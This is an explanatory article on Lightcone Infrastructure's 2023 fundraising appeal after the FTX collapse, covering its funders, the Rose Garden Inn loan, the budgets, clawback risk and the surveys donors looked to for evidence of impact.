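# Lightcone Infrastructure's 2023 funding appeal after the FTX collapse

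## Lightcone and its funders before the appeal

Lightcone Infrastructure is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that runs two discussion websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. On 14 June 2023 its chief executive, Oliver Habryka, asked readers of LessWrong and of the Effective Altruism Forum for $3 million to $6 million to keep Lightcone running for a year. Seven months earlier the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed, ending a grant programme that had given Lightcone about $4 million in 2022. Lightcone was also renovating a hotel it had bought with borrowed money.

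Lightcone's users and donors come mostly from two overlapping groups. The rationality community grew up around LessWrong and shares an interest in how to reason well. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Many people in both groups think advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and some of them work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.

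### From website to campus

LessWrong is a group blog that started from a long series of essays on reasoning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI. Around 2013 Yudkowsky turned to writing fan fiction, and another popular contributor, Scott Alexander, started his own blog. By 2015 the site had a fraction of its former activity. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley charity that teaches reasoning skills, described the loss in *On the importance of Less Wrong, or another single conversational locus*. She argued that there was no longer one place where people would reliably read and answer a well-liked post and call out anyone who later ignored its evidence, so arguments did not build on each other.

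Habryka founded a team in 2017 to revive LessWrong, and it relaunched the site late that year with new software and full-time staff. He announced a change of name and scope in *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* (2021). The website still mattered, he wrote, but keeping it in good order "no longer seems sufficient". By then the team had also written grant-making software that helped to distribute more than $30 million, helped to build and run the EA Forum, supported hundreds of local meetups and held a five-day retreat for 60 to 70 people working against human extinction. In August 2021 it had opened an office in Berkeley. Inside the organisation, "the LessWrong team" had come to mean both the whole staff and the few people who looked after the site.

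In the comments under *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure*, Habryka wrote that he had once expected the online part to achieve more on its own, but now thought people also needed a campus where they could talk in person. A colleague imagined a hub of 500 people in the San Francisco Bay Area within five to ten years, with smaller ones in other cities. Lightcone offered salaries about 30% below industry pay, starting at $150,000 a year. One commenter asked why it should economise at all when EA was "flush with cash", and another put the movement's wealth at about $5 million per active member.

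### The three funders

Most of Lightcone's money came from three sources, and all of it passed through CFAR, its fiscal sponsor (a registered charity that legally houses another project). CFAR also helped with the accounts, while Habryka's team made its own decisions. Anyone with a legal claim on a past donation would therefore have to pursue CFAR.

The oldest of the three funders was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which allocates money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. The SFF combines the judgements of several evaluators into grants using a method called the S-Process. Lightcone wrote the software for it, so it was a supplier to the SFF as well as an applicant. Between 2019 and 2022 the SFF recommended about $3.6 million for LessWrong and then Lightcone. Nearly all of this was Tallinn's money, but the Casey and Family Foundation gave $500,000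 in 2021, and Jed McCaleb, another cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave a small sum.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, came later and gave more. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* records two grants totalling $4.5 million over two years, for work such as running the offices and LessWrong. Its notice of a later grant, *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023), dates them to September 2022. In a June 2023 comment on the appeal, *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding* (2023), Habryka called Open Philanthropy Lightcone's largest funder and Tallinn, through the SFF, its second largest.

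Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, funded the third. The FTX Future Fund launched publicly in late February 2022 to make grants and investments to improve humanity's long-term prospects. By Habryka's tally, Lightcone received $2 million from it that month, another $500,000 in August and $1.5 million in the autumn.

| Funder | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Third quarter of 2019 | $260,000 |
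| Survival and Flourishing Fund | First half of 2020 | $430,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | First half of 2021 | $1,055,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Second half of 2021 | $880,000 |
| FTX Future Fund | February 2022 | $2,000,000 |
| FTX Future Fund | August 2022 | $500,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | September 2022 | $4,500,000 over two years |
| FTX Future Fund | October 2022 | $1,500,000 |
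| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Second half of 2022 | $1,000,000 |

The FTX dates are slightly uncertain. Habryka lists the last grant under November, but lawyers for the bankrupt FTX later told a court that its foundation had approved the grant and paid it in ten transfers on 3 October. The lawyers also counted more money in total than the $4 million on Habryka's list. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* reports, from the court filings, a $2 million grant in March and another $2.9 million in 14 transfers up to October.

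Even on the lower figure, Lightcone depended heavily on FTX, which supplied 42% of its $9.5 million in grants for 2022. Open Philanthropy's money had to last two years, and counting only half of it towards 2022 raises FTX's share to 55%. Lightcone's spending had grown along with its funding. Habryka said that it spent a lot more in 2022 than in previous years, on the offices, shared rental houses, many contractors and half the cost of a machine-learning course it ran with the research group Redwood Research. A large part of the spending also went into a building.

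### Buying the Rose Garden Inn

The Rose Garden Inn is a Berkeley hotel with about 40 rooms and about 20,000 square feet of floor space. It was badly run-down when Lightcone bought it. Hotel zoning allowed Lightcone to hold residential retreats there, which it could not do in an office block. Habryka originally argued for the purchase by saying that the Inn would cost about as much per year as the office space he was already renting.

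Lightcone borrowed $20 million at 5% interest, $16.5 million for the property and $3.5 million for renovation. The interest came to $1 million a year. The money came from Tallinn, but his name was not on the public record. Someone who looked up the sale in the Alameda County Recorder's files found a Singapore holding company instead, and asked about it in a LessWrong post titled *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd*. FTX's lawyers later identified Tallinn as the company's owner. The poster had also found Slimrock on a list of FTX's creditors, so Slimrock may have had money on the exchange.

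The county's files showed an "assignment of rents", which gives a lender a claim on a property's rental income as security for a loan. Slimrock also held a deed of trust, a form of mortgage that lets the lender take the building if the borrower doesn't repay. Habryka said that at some point Lightcone would owe Tallinn either about $16 million or a hotel.

Habryka has said that he decided on the purchase and set the renovation in motion before November 2022. According to FTX's lawyers, the sale closed on or about 4 November, a week before FTX collapsed, and a subsidiary called Lightcone Rose Garden took ownership. The lawyers also allege that in July and August the FTX Foundation wired two payments of $500,000 to the title company handling the sale, as a deposit on the Inn, and that nobody repaid them. He denies that FTX money bought the property, and the matter later went to court.

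Mould and water damage raised the cost of the work. By early 2023 Lightcone had spent more than the renovation part of the loan, and it had to cover the difference with its grants.

### The collapse of FTX

FTX was valued at $32 billion at its peak. The CFTC (2022), the American derivatives regulator, dates FTX's collapse to 11 November 2022. The Future Fund, which had supplied about half of Lightcone's grant income for the year, ended with it.

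Lightcone also faced a possible clawback, in which a bankrupt company demands the return of money it paid out before the bankruptcy. Many grantees had the same worry. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel wrote *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* within days of FTX's collapse, after what the lawyer called "an onslaught of questions". The most common question was whether people would have to return their FTX grants.

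American law gives a bankrupt company two main ways to recover money it paid out. A preference action covers payments from the 90 days before the company filed, on the principle that an insolvent firm should not favour some recipients over others. FTX filed on 11 November, so the window opened on 13 August and included Lightcone's October grant but not the $2 million from the start of the year. A fraudulent transfer claim reaches back at least two years and covers money that a company either moved to cheat its creditors or gave away while insolvent without getting fair value in return. Because a grant is a gift, a claim on the second ground could in principle reach everything that Lightcone had received from FTX.

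Nobody at Lightcone knew whether or when a demand would come. Meanwhile, Habryka was reconsidering what the Inn was for. He had planned to move the Berkeley offices into it, but in January 2023 he decided to close them altogether.

### Why the offices closed

The offices occupied rented WeWork space and served people working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), EA and rationality. About 500 to 600 people used them in total. Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace reported in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023) that the offices cost about $70,000 a month for rent, $35,000 for food and drink and $5,000 for contractors, plus roughly $75,000 a year in staff time. The total was about $1.4 million a year. They estimated that the rent was 1.5 times what it needed to be, because Lightcone had wanted to open within weeks and be able to leave at short notice.

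Pace told the members on 26 January that the last day would be 24 March. Neither he nor Habryka said that Lightcone could not afford to continue. Habryka wrote that he could no longer justify the "effort and energy and money", but he objected to what the money was achieving. Pace's practical complaints were about staff attention. Running two sites split a small team, and he thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week in a place to know how it was working. An office was also hard to experiment with, since Lightcone had promised its members a basic service and had to keep out of their way. He gave the example of SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, which had brought in many people for two and a half months. He would rather have met them at a four-day workshop and invested further in the best few. Money probably still played some part, since by then Lightcone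 was paying rent on one building and interest on another.

Habryka's larger reason was that he had come to doubt the people he was helping. An office speeds up whatever its users are doing, and he had built this one on the assumption that the EA, alignment and rationality communities were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. He had questioned that assumption "even before FTX", as a list of worries he wrote in October 2022 shows. He feared that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, made unsafe systems look safe and drew more investment into AI. He thought that warnings about powerful AI had made people race towards it, and that a substantial fraction of alignment researchers were mainly trying to make their field look legitimate. He also blamed himself for giving in to pressure to keep interesting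 but socially awkward people out of the offices. He allowed that some of this might be ordinary alienation, because his social world had become more professional and less like what he had enjoyed.

He wrote that the collapse gave these doubts "a substantial boost". In January he wrote that FTX was unusual in scale, but that its attitude to honesty was not far from normal for the wider community. He also wrote that he could judge the character of the leaders of Anthropic, an AI company with many ties to EA, only marginally better than he had been able to judge that of FTX's leaders. Pace had similar misgivings about the people he had been inviting. For a year he had relied heavily on people's standing in EA, including whether they had major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX, and he no longer took that as a sign of good work or good motives.

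Readers disputed parts of the diagnosis. One commenter estimated that 10% to 20% of the field was working to make alignment look legitimate. Habryka guessed about 70%, measured by funding and full-time staff, and included essentially all of the safety work at the AI company DeepMind. Rohin Shah, who worked on safety there, replied that such work took up about 10% of his teams' effort and had taken nearer 20% during one project. Habryka had based his view partly on conversations with Shah, and conceded that he had probably misunderstood one of them. All of these figures were impressions, and another commenter suspected that the two sides were counting different people as the field.

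Before the closure, Pace interviewed the heads of three organisations based in the offices and 13 other members, and was more hopeful afterwards about building something for the community again. He imagined an ongoing festival of workshops and retreats, perhaps with a small office for independent researchers. The Inn suited this plan better than WeWork had, but it was still unfinished, and the building work had used up much of what Lightcone raised in 2022. Habryka wrote in June 2023 that without the building work, Lightcone would still have had plenty of money in the bank.

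## What the June 2023 appeal asked for, and the budget behind it

LessWrong's *Lightcone Infrastructure* (2021), the site's index of posts about the organisation, lists the appeal as a one-minute read. Habryka asked for $3 million to $6 million, saying that funding was "quite tight since the collapse of FTX". He gave an email address for donors and a PayPal link for smaller gifts. He mentioned repairs at the Inn, but not the $20 million loan or the risk of clawbacks, and he included no budget. Those details came out in the comments, and on 23 June he added a note to the post telling readers to look there.

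The post also did not suggest how much a reader might give. When a commenter pointed this out, Habryka proposed $1,000 for heavy users of LessWrong who had benefited from it over the years, and said that someone who gave $10,000 or more could probably name a room on the campus. Reaching the bottom of his range would take 3,000 gifts of $1,000, and he said that some people or foundations would have to give far more for Lightcone to survive.

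### The projects on the list

Most of *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding* is a list of Lightcone's work in four groups. The first is its web work, which covers LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and much of the code behind the EA Forum. The second is physical spaces, which covers the offices that had closed in March and the campus under construction at the Inn. The third is grant-making, where Habryka listed the S-Process software and a new programme called Lightspeed Grants. The fourth is a mixture of smaller jobs that he called "community infrastructure" and "community crisis management", which included running events, supporting SERI MATS, maintaining small pieces of software and investigating harm done by people and institutions in Lightcone's own community.

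A later fundraising page by Lightcone Infrastructure describes the smaller jobs in more detail. In December 2021 Lightcone brought about 60 students to Berkeley for two weeks to learn about AI alignment and meet people in the field. Earlier that year it had begun looking for important work in the community that nobody else was doing. This included investigating other organisations. Habryka and Pace spent more than 200 hours investigating the collapse of Leverage Research and interviewed more than 15 people. Lightcone also looked into Nonlinear, another group in the same circles, after former staff reported bad experiences there. After FTX collapsed, Habryka held a series of dinners and at least 15 interviews about the community's part in it. He had promised some sources confidentiality, so he could publish only part of what he learned, and a donor would have struggled to judge what this work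 was worth.

In the post, Habryka did not try to measure how much good any of these projects had done. He thought they had "a decent chance of reducing existential risk" but said it was hard to tell, and readers soon asked for evidence.

### Why an organisation giving away $5 million needed money

Two people who read a draft of the appeal were confused that Lightcone was asking for donations when it had just announced that Lightspeed Grants would give away $5 million in the next two months. Habryka explained in a footnote that the $5 million belonged to Tallinn and other funders, and Lightcone only recommended how they should spend it. To cover its own costs, Lightcone had to apply to the SFF and Open Philanthropy like anyone else.

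The announcement, *Launching Lightspeed Grants Apply by July 6th* (2023), explains how the recommendations worked. About five evaluators read the applications, and each specified how much value every project would produce at different funding levels. The funders decided how much money each evaluator could direct. Software then calculated what each evaluator would fund if nobody else were taking part, and identified overlaps. If four evaluators each gave the same organisation $1,000, the software returned $750 to each, so the organisation received $1,000 rather than $4,000. The refunds went to the next projects on each evaluator's list, and the process repeated until there was almost nothing left to refund. After seeing the results, funders could change the amount they gave or withdraw.

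Habryka designed Lightspeed partly to prevent what he called "donor-chicken", where each donor waits to see whether another will pay first. He also wanted it to be quick. An application was supposed to take one or two hours, and most applicants would hear back within 60 days, compared with several months at some existing funds. In the comments he described Lightspeed as a kind of spinoff of the SFF that would give Tallinn and other donors competing ways to distribute their money.

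Running Lightspeed cost Lightcone money. Habryka later said he had asked Open Philanthropy to pay for developing and operating it, with almost no success. Requests far exceeded the budget. He told unsuccessful applicants that about 600 people and organisations had asked for a total of around $150 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) reported that Lightspeed eventually recommended $9.62 million in grants, nearly twice the planned amount, and that none of it went to Lightcone.

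### The past year's spending

Earlier in 2023, a reader asked under the post about closing the offices, *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* Habryka replied with a list of the year's income, but he was still preparing the accounts for the tax deadline and had no full breakdown of spending. In June, a commenter with experience on the boards of other organisations asked for a profit and loss statement and a balance sheet. Habryka replied with a table of the past year's spending and another for the year ahead.

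| Past year | Spending | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| Campus renovation | $6,250,000 | Construction, plus two core staff and two contractors for nine months |
| Lightcone Offices and Lighthouses | $2,250,000 | Half of one core staff member's time and one contractor for a year |
| LessWrong | $1,200,000 | Three core staff and one contractor for a year, hosting, equipment and prizes |
| Administration and other projects | $800,000 | CFAR's fee, part of Habryka's salary, legal costs, books and retreats |
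| Total | $10,500,000 | About $3,200,000 of this became added property value |

The renovation took 60% of the money and LessWrong 11%. The Lighthouses were shared houses that Lightcone rented. Habryka and Pace had earlier put the cost of running the offices at about $1.4 million a year, so the houses and an extra floor of WeWork space that Lightcone rented for most of the summer of 2022 probably account for much of the remaining $850,000. Little of this spending would recur, because the offices were gone, one Lighthouse had closed by January 2023, and the other had only a few months left.

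Habryka called his own table "pretty misleading" because it treated the renovation as a single year's cost, when he thought it should be spread over five to seven years, and left out any rise in the property's value. It was also a poor guide to later spending, because FTX had paid for so much of that year and Lightcone had since made "massive cuts". He wrote that most of the construction spending had gone into the value of the building, but on his figures the share was only just over half.

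In another comment he made these corrections and estimated the Inn's yearly cost at about $1.15 million. He assumed that the property was worth $19 million and would gain 5% a year. He spread $3.5 million of construction costs over seven years, or $500,000 a year, and added $700,000 for upkeep. The expected gain of $950,000 a year almost cancels the $1 million of interest. Without that gain, the same figures give a cost of about $2.2 million, so the result depends heavily on Berkeley property prices. A rise in the property's value also provides no cash for monthly bills. Habryka accepted this in part, and told readers to think of about $1.5 million a year going to the Inn, with roughly $350,000 of it as very illiquid savings.

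### The budget for the coming year

Habryka described the next 12 months twice, once on the EA Forum and once on LessWrong. He posted the EA Forum version about 13 hours after the appeal, on the same day. The table below compares the two versions. He didn't add up the EA Forum figures himself.

| Coming year | LessWrong | EA Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | $1.6 million | $1.5 million |
| Software and hosting | $0.1 million | Not listed |
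| Interest on the Inn's loan | $1.0 million | $1.7 million, including upkeep |
| Maintenance and supplies | $0.6 million | Included in the line above |
| Remaining renovation | $0.7 million | Not listed |
| Special projects | Not listed | $0.5 million |
| FTX clawbacks | Not listed | $0 to $4 million |
| Rent received | −$1.0 million | Not listed |
| Total | $3.0 million | $3.7 million to $7.7 million |

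The LessWrong budget came to $4 million before rent, more than 60% less than the year before. Salaries covered nine core staff, about half working on LessWrong and half on the campus, and Habryka expected to shift more of their work online. He thought costs would fall again the following year, once the renovation was over and the Inn had a track record that would attract more customers. He mentioned several possible special projects, including printing LessWrong books, running a large alignment conference, awarding research prizes, and paying whistleblowers and investigators, but he had no specific plans and based the special projects budget on past spending.

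The costs Habryka listed on the EA Forum total $3.7 million to $7.7 million, more than the $3 million to $6 million he was asking for. He did not explain the difference, but rental income is a likely reason. The EA Forum list contains only costs, while the LessWrong budget subtracts $1 million of rent. Subtracting the same amount from the EA Forum total gives $2.7 million to $6.7 million, which is $0.3 million below the request at the bottom of the range and $0.7 million above it at the top. This inference would fail if Habryka had already deducted rent from the $1.7 million he listed for the Inn. He probably hadn't, because the $1 million of interest and $700,000 of upkeep in his other comment add up to exactly $1.7 million.

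The clawbacks may account for the rest. Habryka wrote that they were most of the reason his range was so wide. His LessWrong budget includes no money for FTX repayments, and its $3 million total matches the bottom of the appeal's range. Raising the top amount, $6 million, would therefore have left $3 million for repayments. He thought FTX's creditors might ask for as much as $4 million, so Lightcone could still have been $1 million short. He thought Lightcone morally owed about $1.5 million, and repaying that would have brought the year's needs to $4.5 million.

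The $1 million in rent was a forecast for a venue that had barely opened. In June the renovation was nearly finished, and Lightcone expected to host many of the SERI MATS scholars over the summer, along with a few retreats and workshops. It was also talking with Manifold, a company that runs prediction markets, about a forecasting conference for more than 100 people. A few researchers already had offices there, but Habryka said that the office plan was tentative and that he might end up mostly running events. Donors would have to cover any shortfall in rent, so if the Inn earned only half of what he expected, the minimum would rise to $3.5 million.

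### What would happen without the money

Lightcone had spent the money that would otherwise have been its reserve on the Inn. About $3.2 million of it remained as property value, but Lightcone could not use that to pay salaries without selling the building or borrowing more against it. Neither of Habryka's budgets included a cash balance.

The commenter who asked for the accounts also asked what Lightcone would do with twice its budget, and how large a shortfall would probably force it to close. Habryka answered only the first question. He said the extra money would mainly give Lightcone more runway (the time it could keep going without new funding), and so more freedom to take risks. He would also like to run more conferences on AI alignment. He would hire only slightly faster, because he thought organisations often fail by hiring too quickly.

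On the EA Forum, another reader asked what difference the $3 million to $6 million would make, and whether Lightcone would have to cut projects without it. Habryka found this hard to answer because most of the money would go on things like interest and "not-going-bankrupt when the FTX creditors start knocking". With no clawback, interest made up a third of the $3 million he needed, so interest and repayments together would be most of the total only if the repayments exceeded $1 million.

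If donations fell well short, he expected to rent out the Inn more. This could have covered a modest gap, but rental income would have had to quadruple, from $1 million to $4 million, to replace donations entirely. More paying guests would also take up space that Lightcone wanted for its own events and visiting researchers. In the worst case, Lightcone would default on the loan and sell the Inn, which he said would be "a pretty protracted affair that would really hurt". He wrote that a donation that year would mainly raise the chance that Lightcone continued to exist, rather than support any specific programme.

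The appeal was unusual for a donor who cared mainly about LessWrong, because the website cost far less than the Inn, but the same organisation was responsible for both, and a gift for the website could not easily be kept separate from the Inn's debts. Selling the Inn would have ended the interest payments, but it probably wouldn't have produced any money for the website. Habryka valued the property at about $19 million, less than the $20 million loan, and a buyer might have offered less. In an earlier discussion of the purchase, one commenter had argued that the changes that make a building good for workshops make it a worse hotel, and that almost any other buyer would want a hotel. A default would also have hurt Tallinn, whose grants Lightcone still needed.

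## The questions readers raised and the answers they got

Habryka posted the appeal on both LessWrong and the EA Forum. LessWrong readers asked mostly about the Inn and how Lightcone divided its money, while EA Forum readers asked about the debt to FTX's creditors and about evidence that Lightcone's work did any good.

### Was the Inn worth its cost?

A reader on LessWrong asked how much of the $3 million to $6 million would be spent on the Inn, and what difference the building made. Without it, event organisers could use hotels, which would probably charge more and be less pleasant. The reader guessed that the lower prices and nicer surroundings were worth less than the cost of buying, renovating and managing the Inn, work that had also taken up much of the staff's time for over a year.

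Habryka answered by comparing the Inn with Lightcone's old office, two floors of WeWork that had cost about $1.2 million a year for 14,000 square feet. He estimated that the Inn cost about $1.15 million a year for 20,000 square feet indoors and another 20,000 outdoors. But his figures for interest, upkeep and construction, minus the expected rise in the property's value, add up to $1.25 million. At that figure, the Inn cost slightly more than WeWork in total but much less per square foot.

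| Option | Indoor space (sq ft) | Cost per year | Cost per sq ft |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeWork, two floors | 14,000 | $1.2 million | $86 |
| The Inn, Habryka's total | 20,000 | $1.15 million | $58 |
| The Inn, recalculated | 20,000 | $1.25 million | $63 |
| The Inn, if its value did not rise | 20,000 | $2.2 million | $110 |
| Ordinary lease, before utilities and services | 20,000 | $780,000 to $900,000 | $39 to $45 |

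Each percentage point of growth in the property's value is worth $190,000 a year, so 3% growth instead of the 5% Habryka assumed would raise the Inn's cost to about $1.6 million.

The last row of the table comes from another reader, who had been looking for offices in Berkeley that year and thought WeWork was an odd comparison because it charges a premium for short contracts with services included. Ordinary leases were listed at $3.25 to $3.75 per square foot a month, and a tenant who committed for several years could probably pay less. Habryka agreed that this was also a reasonable comparison. He had used WeWork because that was what Lightcone had been paying, and he pointed out that his figure for the Inn included utilities and servicing. On the recalculated total, utilities and servicing would have to add $350,000 to $470,000 a year to an ordinary lease before the Inn became cheaper. But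 an ordinary office has no bedrooms, so a residential event would still need a hotel.

Both comparisons assume that Lightcone would otherwise have rented an office. The first reader had thought the closure of the WeWork offices meant Lightcone no longer wanted an office, and found the Inn's cost more reasonable after learning that it still did. One of Habryka's colleagues also wrote that the vast majority of the space Lightcone had bought was idle, with no set use planned.

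Habryka's estimate left out two large items, staff time and rent from guests. About half of the $1.5 million for salaries in his EA Forum budget was for the campus team, though some of its members would also have had work to do in a rented office. He expected guests to pay $1 million in rent, which would more than cover the staff time if they came.

Lending to Lightcone also cost Tallinn investment returns. Lightcone paid him 5% on his $20 million, while Habryka thought Tallinn had probably earned 10% to 20% a year on his investments over the previous 10 to 15 years. At those rates, Tallinn gave up $1 million to $3 million a year, possibly more than the Inn's whole yearly cost. The comparison is a little unfair, because a loan secured on a building is much safer than cryptocurrency. Habryka guessed that the benefit of diversifying outweighed the lost returns, since existential-risk donors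 held so much of their wealth in technology shares and cryptocurrency. He was "really not confident" about this and said it could easily matter more than everything else in the calculation.

He also had reasons for owning the Inn that had little to do with price. His plans had become less straightforward since FTX collapsed, but he was still excited by the chance to bring newcomers to AI alignment together with peers and experienced mentors. He wanted to build a separate culture that was harder for bad actors to exploit and in which people cared less about looking respectable. He also liked having offices and events on one site, because he could meet many people passing through and invite a few of them to stay.

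His colleague gave more practical reasons. An owner can cover the walls with whiteboards or turn an office into a bedroom without a landlord's permission, so Lightcone could change a whole building's use within days. The Inn's five buildings could simultaneously host a retreat, a few research teams and a weekly lunch for more than 100 people. Lightcone had also nearly leased offices in 2022, but it withdrew when the landlord revealed at the last minute that the lift would be out of use for two months.

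The first reader asked what the Inn added compared with a hotel, and nobody in the thread put a number on it. Lightcone later estimated this by asking organisations it already knew for the highest price they would pay before preferring their next-best venue. It charged them halfway between that price and its marginal cost, the extra cost of hosting the event. Habryka (2024), in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, reported that the organisers' figures averaged about twice the marginal cost. At that ratio, an event that cost Lightcone $10,000 to host was worth about $20,000 to its organiser, who paid $15,000. Assuming the same ratio for all events, he estimated that $2.8 million of yearly revenue would mean about $3.7 million of value. Organisers had a reason to give low figures, because higher ones raised their price. But many were charities spending donated money, so the estimate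 should persuade only a donor who already thinks their events are worth funding.

### Should the FTX money go back?

In his EA Forum budget, Habryka estimated that Lightcone morally owed FTX's creditors about $1.5 million, and he thought they might demand $4 million. He wrote that the legal position was very unclear and did not explain either number, but both match his own list of FTX grants. The grants total $4 million, and the last one, which FTX paid less than six weeks before filing for bankruptcy, was for $1.5 million. He may have felt that Lightcone had a weaker claim to money it received so close to the bankruptcy, but that is only a guess.

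In the comments on *Lightcone Infrastructure/LessWrong is looking for funding*, Robi Rahman worried that saying this online might encourage people to sue for much more. He wondered whether lawyers looked for FTX cases the way ambulance-chasers look for accidents. Habryka replied within an hour. He said he had made "a conscious decision" to discuss it after thinking about it for a few hours and talking to others with a stake in the matter, including CFAR, which would have to answer any claim.

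Habryka thought that naming a figure did not change anyone's incentives much, and said he was willing to withhold the money from anyone who tried "something extortive". His first point is plausible, because FTX's lawyers could find the grants in the company's own records. Publicly stating that it owed $1.5 million could still have hurt Lightcone in negotiations by giving the other side a minimum to start from. He admitted that even talking about the subject felt "kind of messy".

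Another commenter, Jason, appreciated that Lightcone had told prospective donors about its legal and ethical exposure, though he accepted that other organisations might have good reasons not to disclose theirs. The disclosure mattered to donors because a gift meant for LessWrong could end up with FTX's creditors. Lightcone later settled with FTX's estate for $1.7 million, close to the amount Habryka had named.

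### Could donors pay for LessWrong alone?

One LessWrong reader wanted to support the website but preferred not to fund SERI MATS, and asked what the options were. Habryka said that the coming year's expenses were too entangled for donors to fund one project but not another. He did consider donors' preferences, so telling him to do more of one kind of work would have some effect. But he thought donors would mostly have to average Lightcone's impact across all its work and decide whether the whole was good enough.

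His colleague replied that Lightcone was subsidising SERI MATS much less than the reader probably thought. For an earlier group of scholars, the colleague had spent a couple of weeks adding a second floor to the Lightcone Offices, which included furnishing it and hiring another person to help run it, and had later closed it when demand fell. SERI MATS paid nothing towards the colleague's salary for this work. In the summer of 2023, it was paying "well over $100k" to use two and a half of the Inn's buildings for two months. Lightcone expected most other groups holding workshops there to pay too. The colleague described this as a change of principle. Lightcone had treated its resources as shared across its community, and now wanted to use prices to gauge how much people valued the space.

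SERI MATS paid more than $100,000, which was probably close to its share of the Inn's costs. It used half the buildings for a sixth of the year, or a twelfth of the Inn's yearly capacity if the buildings are of similar size. A twelfth of the $1.25 million cost is about $104,000. If the property did not gain value, the share would be about $183,000, and SERI MATS may not have paid enough to cover it. Either way, charging for space did not let the reader keep a donation from going towards the Inn's loan.

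A large funder could treat LessWrong separately from Lightcone's other work, as this reader wanted. In its 2023 grants, Open Philanthropy recommended $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 as an "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work. Small donors could not do this, and earmarking their gifts would have had little effect anyway. If someone gave $1,000 for the website, Lightcone could move $1,000 of its unrestricted money from the website to the Inn.

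Donors raised the issue again in 2024 in the comments on *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. One valued the website and feared that the campus would endanger it. Another would have gladly recommended giving to the campus but was not confident that LessWrong was better than having separate blogs. Habryka gave much the same answer as in 2023. He said that his core staff moved between projects and that he could not reduce the loan payments, which made up $2 million of the next year's $3 million in expenses.

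### Was there evidence of impact?

On 15 June, the day after the appeal, Vasco Grilo asked on the EA Forum whether there was "any impact/cost-effectiveness analysis" of Lightcone's past work that he could check. His question received more votes than most comments in the thread, but nobody replied.

Some evidence was available from a survey Open Philanthropy ran in late 2020. It covered 217 people, most of whom worked on or were interested in protecting humanity's long-term future. Eli Rose explained in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the survey was by invitation, and that Open Philanthropy mostly chose people it expected to have especially valuable careers. Open Philanthropy wanted to learn what had drawn them into the work and helped them do more good.

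The survey named 34 organisations, writings and discussion groups, and asked how each had affected the respondent. "Slightly helped" scored 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, with matching negative scores for anything that had hindered the respondent. Open Philanthropy multiplied each score by a weight, its rough guess at how much good that person's career would do. It added the results to get each item's weighted impact points, then divided each organisation's cost by its points to get a cost per point.

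Habryka published some of these costs in 2024. The relaunched LessWrong cost $46 per point, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, cost $88. The Centre for Effective Altruism and the EA Forum together cost $223, and CFAR cost $273. Only SPARC, a summer programme for high-school students, cost less than LessWrong, at $9, but that figure excludes the value of the time given by volunteers, who did most of the work. A point has no meaning outside the survey, so the figures are useful only for comparison. LessWrong cost about half as much per point as 80,000 Hours. The list was also incomplete. Open Philanthropy chose which organisations to include partly by how easily it could get their budgets, and Habryka removed one that had ranked below LessWrong because it asked him to.

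Rose gave several reasons to treat the survey with caution. It mostly collected success stories, so it shows little about people an organisation drove away. This matters for LessWrong because respondents reported negative feelings and effects more often for items associated with the rationality community than for others. The sample was also small, and Open Philanthropy did not test whether differences between organisations were statistically significant. Most of the effects the survey recorded happened between 2015 and 2018, and the new LessWrong did not exist until late 2017.

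Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023, and Habryka used it to compare Lightcone with other projects. This time he had counts of how often respondents picked each item as one of their top four influences, after answering questions about many items by name, rather than costs per point. He divided the counts by what he thought each project had spent between 2020 and early 2023. He estimated yearly spending at about $6 million for 80,000 Hours, $5 million for university groups, $6 million for EA Global conferences and $2.3 million for Lightcone, excluding construction at the Inn.

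He called this "an abuse of numbers", and one of his calculations doesn't match the figures he gave. His results for 80,000 Hours and the conferences imply a period of three and a quarter years. Over that period, Lightcone's 55 mentions (40 for LessWrong and 15 for its other work) come to 7.4 per million dollars, but he reported 6.8. He may have used a slightly higher budget than he stated. Lightcone ranks first with either figure.

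How the survey asked the question matters much more. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Asya Bergal, 2026) gives counts from another part of the 2023 survey, where the 329 respondents listed their top four influences without seeing any names. The table below applies Habryka's budgets to both sets of counts.

| Project | Mentions with names shown | Per $1 million | Mentions without names | Per $1 million |
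|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 55 | 7.4 | 15 | 2.0 |
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | 6.4 | 66 | 3.4 |
| University groups | 90 | 5.5 | 82 | 5.0 |
| EA Global conferences | 70 | 3.6 | 38 | 1.9 |

When respondents answered without seeing a list of names, Lightcone fell from first place to third, about level with the conferences, and university groups came first. Seeing a list can remind people of something that helped them, but it can also lead them to name organisations they just like. In the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when respondents saw its name, and 13th or 15th when they did not. The unprompted counts may also undervalue LessWrong, because Yudkowsky's writing, which many people read on the site, is listed separately with 37 mentions.

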